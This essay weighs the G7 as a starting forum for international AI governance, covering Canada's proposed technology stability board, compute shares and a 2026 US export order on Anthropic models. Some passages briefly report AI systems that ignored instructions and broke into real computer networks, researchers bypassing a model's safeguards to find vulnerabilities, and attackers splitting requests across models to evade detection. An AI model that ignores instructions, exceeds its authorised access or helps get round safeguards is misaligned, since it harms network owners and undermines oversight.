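# The G7 as a starting forum for international AI governance, and how China and other AI powers could be included

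## What the G7 is, which states lead in AI, and what a global AI institution would do

The Group of Seven, or G7, is an informal club of rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders meet once a year, and the European Union takes part. Since 2023 the group has worked on advanced artificial intelligence through the Hiroshima AI Process, which includes a voluntary code of conduct for developers. In September 2026 Canada proposed a "technology stability board", an international body on AI safety. China is building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The question is whether a global institution for AI should begin in the G7, and how China and other states with advanced AI, most of them outside the group, would become equal participants.

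### How the G7 works

Six countries held the first G7 summit in 1975 at Rambouillet, outside Paris, after the first oil crisis. Canada joined the next year, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, the year after that. The G7 has no formal membership criteria. Its members' economies came to about $55 trillion in 2025, some 45 percent of the world total, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank.

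The G7 has no treaty, and the French Foreign Ministry, in *France’s action in the G7* (2026), describes it as having "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". The country holding the presidency, which rotates each January, therefore sets the agenda, hosts the summit, provides the resources and decides which outsiders to invite. France holds the presidency in 2026 and hosted the leaders at Évian-les-Bains in June. The United States takes over in 2027.

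Most of the bargaining happens before the leaders arrive at the summit. Each leader has a personal representative, called a sherpa, who works on the texts throughout the year. Ministers meet separately, in what officials call tracks. France runs seven tracks, covering foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, the digital sector, the environment and home affairs, with almost sixty working groups in all.

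The G7's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Their agreements have no legal force, and each government decides whether and how to carry them out under its own laws. Consensus has been scarce lately, and the leaders issued no joint final communiqué in 2025 or 2026. At Évian they issued separate statements on single subjects instead. The G7 has no secretariat, but it can start bodies that do. The French Foreign Ministry credits it with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

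The host country chooses which guests to invite. Canada invited nine countries in 2025, among them India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea attended the Évian summit. China received no invitation, though President Emmanuel Macron held a virtual meeting with its vice premier.

A state can move from guest to equal member in stages, as Russia did. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *The G7* reports that from 1991 the Russian president met the seven leaders only after their summit had ended. He joined the political discussions from 1994 and most sessions from 1997, except a few on the world economy and finance. The group renamed itself the G8 in 1998, but Russian leaders did not attend every session until 2003. The other members suspended Russia at an emergency meeting in March 2014, after it moved against Crimea.

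A *founding member* of an institution is a state that helps write its first rules. A *full participant* is a state with the same vote, information, posts and duties as any other member, whenever it joined. A member is not always a full participant. Russia, for example, belonged to the "G8" for five years before it took part in all the meetings. A state that was not a founder can become a full participant through *accession*, the process of joining an existing body.

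Three other bodies could take up work on AI, and China belongs to two of them.

| Body | Members | How it decides | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven states, with the EU taking part | By consensus, without legal force | Outside |
| G20 | Nineteen states, the EU and the African Union | By consensus, without legal force | Member |
| OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) | About forty states, mostly rich market economies | By agreement of all members; its formal Decisions bind them, its Recommendations do not | Outside |
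| United Nations | 193 states | In the General Assembly, one vote per state, with resolutions that mostly recommend; in the Security Council, by a vote of fifteen states that can bind all members | Member, with a veto in the Security Council |

The G20's member states have about 85 percent of the world's output and two-thirds of its people, and they include Russia as well as China. The G7's supporters see its small size as its advantage. *Advancing the G7's Relationship with Africa through AI* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, praised what "a small group of close friends with shared values" had achieved on AI in 2023. It also noted that China calls the G7 an "elite club".

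### Which states lead in AI

An *AI power* is a state whose companies, chips, computing capacity or talent give it substantial influence over advanced AI. The United States and China are far ahead of the rest. A *middle power* has some influence on AI, but less than those two. Examples are Canada, France, India and South Korea.

Computing capacity, or compute, means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates each country's share from customs records and production data. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025.

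The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but many are smuggled in. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025. Chinese firms also rent remote access to chips in other countries. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together are probably almost half of what China uses.

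The two countries look closer in the number of models they produce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong had one each. These counts come from a list that Epoch AI picks by hand, and they give minor and major models equal weight. The strongest models are American. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US Congress in April 2026 that China's best models trailed by several months or more. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) also stressed that Chinese laboratories make real innovations of their own. China already leads in AI publications, citations and patents granted.

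Chip production involves a different set of countries. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) lists Samsung of South Korea at 5.9 percent and China's SMIC at 5.4 percent. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, a market South Korea dominates. SK hynix has 50 percent of that market, Samsung 33 percent, and the American firm Micron most of the rest, according to 박's *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (2026).

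The Netherlands matters because the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. US-led controls have kept those machines out of China. Chan explained that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC therefore has to make advanced chips on older equipment, which produces more defective chips and raises the cost of each usable one. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia.

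Outside the United States, the G7 countries have much less of this than their wealth would suggest. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to have less computing power than one American site, the Amazon and Anthropic cluster in Indiana, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). Neither Italy nor South Korea had a publicly known major concentration of operating AI chips. Germany, Japan and France used to lead in high-performance computing, but by May 2025 they had only marginal roles in AI clusters, according to Epoch AI. The United Kingdom has a government institute that tests *frontier* models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Japan is stronger in the materials and equipment for chipmaking.

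India and the Gulf states matter mainly as places to build data centres. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled where a data centre would be most profitable, and found that how quickly it could start running mattered more than electricity prices or tax breaks. The United States and the UAE ranked highest. India was fifth, and would rise to second if it could build a year faster.

That makes ten AI powers, counting the Gulf states as one. Four of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan, are in the G7. The other six are China, South Korea, India, the Gulf states, Taiwan and the Netherlands. The Netherlands is represented indirectly through the EU, while Taiwan belongs to none of the four bodies in the table. Some experts once proposed a "D10" of democracies, made up of the G7 plus Australia, India and South Korea, which would have included two of the six.

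The G7 contains most of the world's AI compute and the best models, but almost entirely because of the United States, and the other members depend on decisions in Washington. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how Anthropic extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The order also applied to other G7 countries, and the government later lifted it.

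### What a global AI institution would do

Proposals for such an institution differ widely on what it should do. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes Maas and Villalobos's review of 47 proposals, which sorted the possible functions into seven kinds. These include building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies, conducting joint research and sharing the benefits. Ho and colleagues, whom Natorski also cites, proposed four separate bodies, one each for scientific positions on advanced AI, norms and standards, access to the technology, and research on its safety.

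The functions that bear most directly on the risks of frontier AI are scientific assessment, standards, testing before release, incident sharing, emergency coordination and verification. These functions do not all need the same members.

Scientific assessment is the function that least requires China and other AI powers outside the G7 to take part. An expert panel can review published research from any country, and governments can use its findings without joining the institution. The panel would still be weaker without Chinese scientists, since China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, by Stanford HAI's count.

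Standards, meaning agreed methods for building and checking models, can also start with a few countries, because a company that wants to sell in those countries has a reason to meet their standards wherever it is based. This works less well for models that anyone can download and run for free, and many of the most popular ones are Chinese. Chan told Congress that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models.

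Testing a model before release requires the developer's consent or a government that can compel the developer. American and Chinese institutions helped develop about 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. A body that included the United States but not China could therefore test most frontier models before release, but it would get Chinese models only once they were public, unless their developers volunteered them earlier.

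Incident sharing means pooling reports of accidents and misuse so that a failure in one place can warn people elsewhere. If an AI power is absent, the pooled reports are incomplete. For example, Chan describes how an attacker can deliberately spread requests across American and Chinese models to get around the providers' separate safety policies and escape detection. If the companies don't share information, each might see only part of the attack.

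In an emergency, such as a fast-moving cyberattack that uses AI, the government with authority over the developer or the data centre has to act. A small group can arrange this among its own members. If the system is running in China, the group needs a channel to Beijing, although that could be a line between two governments rather than a seat for China in an institution.

Verification depends on membership more than an institution's other functions do. It means checking that states and companies keep a promise, such as a limit on the computing power they use to train a model, and inspectors cannot count chips in a country that refuses them entry. Outsiders can make only rough estimates. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 processors were smuggled into China through 2025. Nobody could enforce a limit using estimates this imprecise. A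 verified limit on frontier AI therefore needs both the United States and China to take part, and probably also the states that make the chips or host large data centres.

### Three views on who should start

The main disagreement is over the *starting forum*, the group of states that first agrees on an institution before others join. Some think the G7 should start, because a few like-minded states can agree quickly, and that China and others should join later. Others think democracies should build the institution and leave China out, so that states with shared values set the terms for the technology. A third group wants China among the founding members, because they doubt that it would accept or follow rules it had no part in writing.

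## The case for starting in the G7 and admitting others later

Supporters of starting in the G7 want the seven governments to agree on an institution and get it running, and China and the other AI powers to join later by accession. They claim that seven governments can build something useful soon, and that enlarging a working institution is easier than founding a universal one. They can hold this view and still think that an institution without China would not be good enough.

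### Why a small group would go first

One argument for starting in the G7 is that a small group has fewer potential disputes to settle. Seven governments form 21 pairs that might disagree, the G20's 21 members form 210, and the 193 member states of the United Nations form 18,528. Requiring consensus widens the gap because any party can block an agreement. If each government independently had a 5 percent chance of rejecting a given draft, all seven would accept it about 70 percent of the time, all 21 about a third of the time, and all 193 about once in 20,000 attempts. Large groups do reach agreements, but often by weakening the text until nobody objects. A small group should therefore be able to agree on stricter rules, and to do so faster.

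Governments do not object at random, though, and one determined opponent can block agreement in a group of any size. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He rejected global regulation again in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Because the United States can block any G7 text, the group can act quickly only where Washington agrees.

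Trust is another reason to start small. A body that tests models before release would hold dangerous information, such as a reliable way to make a model break into computer systems. Governments share such information more readily with allies than with rivals, and six of the G7 countries belong to NATO, while Japan has its own defence treaty with the United States. In Dublin in June 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of the importance of "sharing the defences, having common standards" and holding back powerful models until others are ready, CTV News reported. Sharing defences means telling partners about a weakness before attackers find it, and the United States would be unlikely to do that if China were a member. Trust among the seven also has limits. That same month, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model, including for its G7 partners.

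The G7 countries also host most of the leading AI developers outside China, and the great majority of these are in the United States. The group could therefore start testing models before release without help from non-members.

da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, relied on this point before the 2025 summit. They argued that no other transparency scheme had as much support from states and companies as the G7's reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire on developers' safety practices. American support mattered most to them. They wanted governments to make the questionnaire compulsory and a council of experts and interested groups to assess the answers. They called this a piecemeal approach and thought it suited the geopolitical conditions. Their argument covers only the first stage of the plan, however, as they did not discuss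 how China might come in.

The second stage depends on the claim that governments are more willing to join a working institution than to help design a new one. Applicants can see the institution's budget, rules and benefits, while founders have to guess what it will cost and who will dominate it. Governments also have a reason to join if only members receive early warnings about dangerous models. Outsiders' companies may have to meet the members' standards to sell abroad, though their governments have no vote on those standards.

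There is some evidence that small AI initiatives grow. Natorski, who reviewed AI diplomacy up to mid-2025, observed that a few like-minded countries tend to launch new initiatives and then bring in other partners case by case. An American declaration on the military use of AI grew from 47 supporting states in 2023 to 58 by the end of 2024. The Global Partnership on AI, a forum led by Canada and France, began in 2020 with 14 states and the EU and grew to 29 members. The group of governments supporting the Hiroshima AI Process reached 54 states and the EU, including India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

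Natorski does not name China among the newcomers in these three cases. The commitments were also easy to accept because they were voluntary and involved no inspections. A body that tested models before release would require much more of a new member. The cases make it plausible that a G7 institution could attract middle powers, but they give little reason to expect that it would attract a rival. China did sign an AI declaration alongside the United States at Britain's Bletchley summit in 2023, but it was an original signatory and did not join later.

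### Canada's technology stability board

Canada has come closest to trying the plan. In mid-September 2026, after several weeks of public alarm over AI systems that had ignored instructions and broken into real computer networks, Carney said that a global "technology stability" body would make sense. His model was the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across countries. He became its chairman in November 2011, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*.

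Other Western leaders were working on similar ideas. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Carney to ask him to join a plan for a new regulatory framework, and that Carney agreed within ten minutes. Carney also discussed AI regulation with President Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, the French islands off Newfoundland. By Monday 21 September, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, had published a two-page paper that suggested a global supervisory regime. These leaders and their aides told the *Journal* they saw the United States as reluctant to deal with the risks.

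The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed the board with G20 countries on Friday 18 September and with his G7 counterparts the following Tuesday. He said the board would evaluate AI models before their release, which is the most definite thing either man has said about its work. Solomon did not explain who would run the tests, whether developers would have to take part, or what would happen to a model that failed.

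Canada was also working through the UN. On the day of Solomon's G7 talks, Carney signed a statement in which 20 countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) noted that Trump gave his speech against global control the same day.

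Solomon sounded more modest on Wednesday. When reporters asked whether Canada was taking a leadership role, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to a $150 million investment in the work of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer who is trying to build safer systems (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026).

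Progress on the board has been slow since then. In November, Carney attended the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Ten weeks after his talks with the G7, he was still arguing that the board should exist. This counts against the claim that a small group can act quickly, although ten weeks is a short time in diplomacy.

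Press accounts of the proposal don't report whether Carney or Solomon meant China to be a member, or when it might join. The indirect evidence is mixed. The G20's leaders created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, and Euromoney's *Carney aims to make FSB more than just a talking shop* says its 24 members include leading emerging economies. China is a member, so a close copy of the board would probably include China early. Solomon also spoke to G20 countries before the G7, which is consistent with including China early. Carney met China's president, Xi Jinping, in November, but EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) pointed out that the Canadian account of the meeting named no mechanism or timetable for cooperation.

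Yet in June Carney had backed something narrower. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of the two companies proposed a coalition under American leadership at the Évian summit, and that Canada agreed. The lunch produced nothing binding. So little is public about the technology stability board that it could become a G7 body that admits China later or a wider body with China among its founders, and Canada should not be counted as committed to either.

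In Dublin, a few days before the Évian summit, Carney said of the G7 in general that it "no longer runs the world or pretends to". He was explaining why the summit would include countries such as Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya, and said these partners would bring "a broader element of the solution". In his account, the seven still convene the meeting, and they add others because they cannot solve the problem alone. He did not conclude that the G7 should hand its work to a larger forum or that the guests should become members.

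A guest, however, has no veto and no assurance of another invitation. China was not even a guest at Évian, although France's G7 presidency had reported that the imbalances in the world economy could not be solved without it.

### Standards that governments can enforce

A quick agreement will achieve little if companies can ignore it. At Évian, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would cooperate with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary published on 1 July, advised the G7 to accept the offer with two changes. It said the standards should be enforceable, because under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". It also said governments and civil society should take part alongside the companies, with governments overseeing the whole process.

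Brookings separated technical standards, such as how an AI model connects to other software, from behavioural ones, which cover what a company does with its power. Behavioural standards would cover, for instance, whether the company lets outside developers connect to its systems, gives others access to computing capacity, and submits to audits. These examples concern competition more than catastrophic accidents. A safety institution would need further standards, for instance on testing before release, but it could enforce them in the same way.

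The G7 could have its standards enforced without a treaty. Brookings took two examples from finance. Countries that fail the standards of the Financial Action Task Force risk being blacklisted, which hurts them in financial markets. National regulators enforce the Basel rules on how much capital banks must hold. Each G7 government could similarly make compliance with AI standards a condition of selling a model in its market. The G7's lack of legal powers would then matter less, because national law would enforce the standards. A Chinese company that wanted to sell in those markets would have to comply even before China joined, which would give Beijing a reason to seek a vote on the standards. Brookings did not go that far. It addressed the leaders of the major democratic economies and proposed no way for China to join.

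Letting civil society groups and companies help write the standards weakens the argument for small numbers, because seven governments would no longer bargain alone and the talks would take longer. The G7 could limit the delay by consulting widely but leaving the final decision to governments. Natorski found that states usually make AI agreements this way, consulting other groups early and then negotiating the final text among themselves.

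By mid-September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working on Hassabis's idea for a standards body, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry polices its own brokers. That month Trump also brought together several executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) described as mainly about self-regulation.

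Supporters of starting in the G7 see a need to hurry, since AI companies will write the first rules if governments spend years seeking a universal agreement. But the G7 route has become difficult, because enforceable standards for American developers require American law, and the US government has so far preferred to let the industry regulate itself.

### A coalition without either superpower

Some people would solve the American problem by starting without the United States. In June 2026, during the week of the Évian summit, policy experts met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that Bengio oversees. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported that speakers wanted middle powers, possibly led by Canada, to create a new authority over AI companies, separate from both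 the United States and China. In a speech at Davos that January, Carney had called on middle powers to work together. The meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous. Bengio, who spoke on the record, said that Canada and its allies could help shape a safer path for AI, but BetaKit did not quote him calling for a separate coalition.

The coalition would gain independence, because Washington could not veto its rules and a change in American policy would not bring the institution down. States that distrust both superpowers might find it easier to join. One participant, just back from California, said that staff at several leading AI companies were very concerned about the speed of development and wanted middle powers to act, because they did not see the US government as a reliable partner. This is one unnamed person's account of private conversations, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers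 generally think.

The coalition would have little control over frontier AI development. A policy adviser at the same meeting said that if Carney called for a pause in the development of AI capabilities, "nothing would happen", because Canada does not have the right chips. The adviser wanted a coalition partly to get them. Countries other than the United States and China have less than a fifth of the world's AI compute between them, so a pause by all of them would leave most frontier development untouched. They could apply some pressure, because advanced chip production depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. But if they threatened to withhold supplies from American companies, they would start a confrontation with the United States, which protects several of them.

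In November, a group much like this issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It consisted of Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when things go wrong. The signatories also committed to common technical standards and to disclosing frontier models' capabilities and risks. The declaration is open to new signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it.

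Six governments obtained promises from two of the leading American developers without the US government taking part. A middle-power coalition has more influence than its share of AI chips would suggest, as long as companies cooperate. But a company can change its mind, and it was not clear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The US government can also overrule a company, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

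The Paris Call supports the claim that small groups can move first, but it weakens the case for the G7 as that group, since only two of the six governments are G7 members. Because the United States is a member, the G7 could bind the most important developers, but only if Washington agreed. Washington will also set the G7's agenda when it takes over the presidency in 2027. As long as the current American position holds, the G7 may not reach any agreement, whereas the middle powers can reach a modest one.

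### Would the first rules lock in the founders' interests?

The main objection to the two-stage plan is that China might never gain real equality, even in the second stage. Founders decide who votes, where the staff work, which tests count and how dangerous a model must be before the rules apply to it. If the institution works by consensus, each founder can later block changes to any of these. Companies that have spent money meeting the original standards will also resist changes. A state invited later can accept the rules or stay out, but it may be unable to change them, even with a full vote.

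This can happen even if the founders don't intend to disadvantage the latecomer. For example, they might require every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply by switching it off, but a company that publishes its model for anyone to download could not, because it doesn't control the copies. Many of the most popular downloadable models are Chinese. Even if the founders had sound safety reasons for the rule, it would burden Chinese companies much more than it would most of their American competitors, and no Chinese official would have been present to suggest another way to reach the same goal.

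The Global Partnership on AI is a mild example of founders remaining dominant after others join. Its membership roughly doubled, but Natorski recounts that the dominance of France and Canada in its organisation strained its work. In 2024 its members decided to tie it more closely to the OECD. An uncertain budget and an unclear mandate also hurt the partnership, so the founders were not the only cause of its troubles. Even so, the friction arose among friendly states over an organisation that could not bind anyone. China would have more reason to object to such dominance in a body with more at stake.

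Supporters can reply that if governments do not write the first rules together, AI companies will, or Washington and Beijing will each write their own. Those rules would serve narrower interests than an agreement among seven governments. This is a fair answer to people who want to wait for a universal treaty, but a weaker one to those who would invite China at the outset, since they also want governments to begin now.

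More practically, the founders can make the rules easy to change. The founding text could give new members the same vote and the same information as the original ones, let them reopen the standards when they join, and schedule a full review after a few years. The G7 could also begin with work that gives no country much advantage, such as shared methods for testing models, and wait to set limits on AI development until China is a member.

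China would have bargaining power when it applied to join, because no one can verify a worldwide limit on frontier AI without China. The founders would therefore have good reason to reopen their rules. India or Kenya could not count on the same treatment, so rules fixed by the founders might be a bigger problem for weaker states that join later than for China, even though most of the debate is about China.

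Much depends on whether the founders put these promises in writing at the start, when they need other states' goodwill and have little to give up. Once the institution is running, they have posts, votes and influence to lose. Partial membership can last a long time. The G7 finance ministers kept meeting without Russia throughout its years in the G8, from 1998 to 2014. China also has an alternative, and the longer it waited for equal terms in a G7 institution, the more it would have invested in WAICO.

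## The case for a coalition of democracies that leaves China out

A G7 institution that admitted China would eventually have to share its tests, warnings and votes with Beijing. Some people think the democracies should not plan for that. They want democratic governments to write the rules for AI while their countries still lead, keep advanced chips and the best models away from China, and negotiate with Beijing, if at all, from a position of strength. The heads of leading American AI companies took a version of this plan to the G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026. Five days earlier, the US government had cut off its G7 allies from two of the most advanced American models.

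### Why supporters would keep China out

The argument begins with how a government could abuse powerful AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that in the wrong hands it could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy". A surveillance system could work out intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available data, and an army of automated drones could carry out unlawful orders that soldiers might refuse. Amodei wanted democracies to guard against these abuses at home too. But a one-party state has no independent courts or free elections to stop them, so it matters a great deal who gets the technology first.

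Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI so that they can shape its rules and norms. Anthropic thinks that democracies are already in the stronger position because they lead in computing capacity, and that their main task is "to avoid squandering our advantage".

The obvious way to defend that lead is to control access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Governments can refuse to license chip exports, but they can't stop Chinese researchers from having good ideas. Chhabra added that since September 2025 Anthropic had refused to serve companies with majority owners based in China, wherever those companies operate.

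The case for withholding models rests mostly on cybersecurity. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever gets it first. If hospitals and power companies in the democracies have it some months before a rival's hackers do, they can repair the flaws in time.

To run such a blockade, the G7 would need the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to help control the supply of chips, so the coalition would have to be wider than the G7 even though it excluded China.

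Supporters can at least count on the G7 leaders sharing a motive. On the eve of the Évian lunch, Kirton (2026) wrote in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that all of them, including Trump, wanted to prevent China from winning the AI race. But they can still disagree about which of them gets the best models.

### What Washington ordered in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, built on the same underlying system. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few partners for cyber defence. On the evening of 12 June, the company received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and switched both models off.

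The government cut off Anthropic's users with an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Four members of Congress identified it as such in their own letter of 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026) and asked Lutnick to confirm his legal authority. Kirton instead described the action as an executive order signed by Trump. Trump did sign an executive order on AI on 2 June, but it set up a voluntary process for companies to show their models to the government before release.

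Lutnick's letter required a license for foreign access rather than banning it outright. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of a copy, Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access, "until further notice". The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, including Americans.

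The legal basis was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by lawyers at Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds: one allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other concerns items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The lawyers knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner. The department had also told industry three times, most recently in 2014, that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. Lutnick used a provision written with rivals in mind, and it applied equally to Canadians and Germans.

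The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, and its tests covered only this bypass, not the full abilities of Mythos. Still, if the tests were right, the order denied America's allies a capability that China already had.

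The order is no longer in force. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos. Four days later he withdrew the requirement for both models, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July. Access to Mythos was restored first for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to partners abroad.

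The US government still has the power it used to issue the order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Lutnick could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included reporting malicious activity to the government. In July the head of the export control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal". S&P Global (2026) also reported him saying that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The State Department, which is responsible for relations with allies, therefore has no guaranteed say before Washington cuts off their access.

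### The lunch at Évian

The G7 leaders met the AI executives over a working lunch on 17 June, the last day of the summit. Trump brought Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also took part, as did some of the summit's guests, including South Korean President Lee Jae Myung.

About a dozen companies sent executives. Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI represented the three leading American laboratories. Meta and Salesforce also attended, as did Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Synthesia of Britain, Domyn of Italy, Sakana AI of Japan and Sarvam AI of India.

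The lunch was private, and the boldest proposals are known only from anonymous sources. Constantin cites a CNBC report in which two of them said Amodei and Hassabis wanted a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. One said Amodei's plan was for countries to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models, where someone decides who may use a model and on what conditions. The countries would also trade chips and critical components without China, and work together against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Anthropic declined to comment. Hassabis's proposed standards body was part of the same plan.

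The evidence of Carney's support also comes from anonymous sources. Two people told CNBC he had agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, which is much weaker than promising to follow its lead. His office did not respond.

Altman's proposal is better documented because OpenAI published it in a briefing. He wanted an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. That wording doesn't exclude China, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described a narrower forum to reporters. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that he spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries", led by the United States. He added that countries could keep their access to frontier models by helping to create standards. That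 would give the allies a strong reason to join and give Washington considerable influence over the standards.

Hemmadi (2026), in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*, cites Lehane as saying that Carney compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board. Three months later, Carney used the same model for his technology stability board. The comparison came up in a discussion about a body for democracies, although the Financial Stability Board includes China.

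The next day, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, openly described a consensus on finding "a way to align standards between the democracies" and said a democracy should hold second place in AI, behind the United States. Trump called the meeting excellent and said America was leading China.

Meanwhile, the leaders had been discussing how to get around Lutnick's order. Three unnamed diplomats told Reuters about a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Several delegations had raised the idea, mainly with Lutnick, at the summit's opening dinner. The partners could be countries or companies, which would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China.

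Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) named the French president as the leader of these talks. Sources quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) appealed to American fears by saying that if Washington did not want China to catch up, "let's set up trusted partners to exchange innovations". The White House replied only that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

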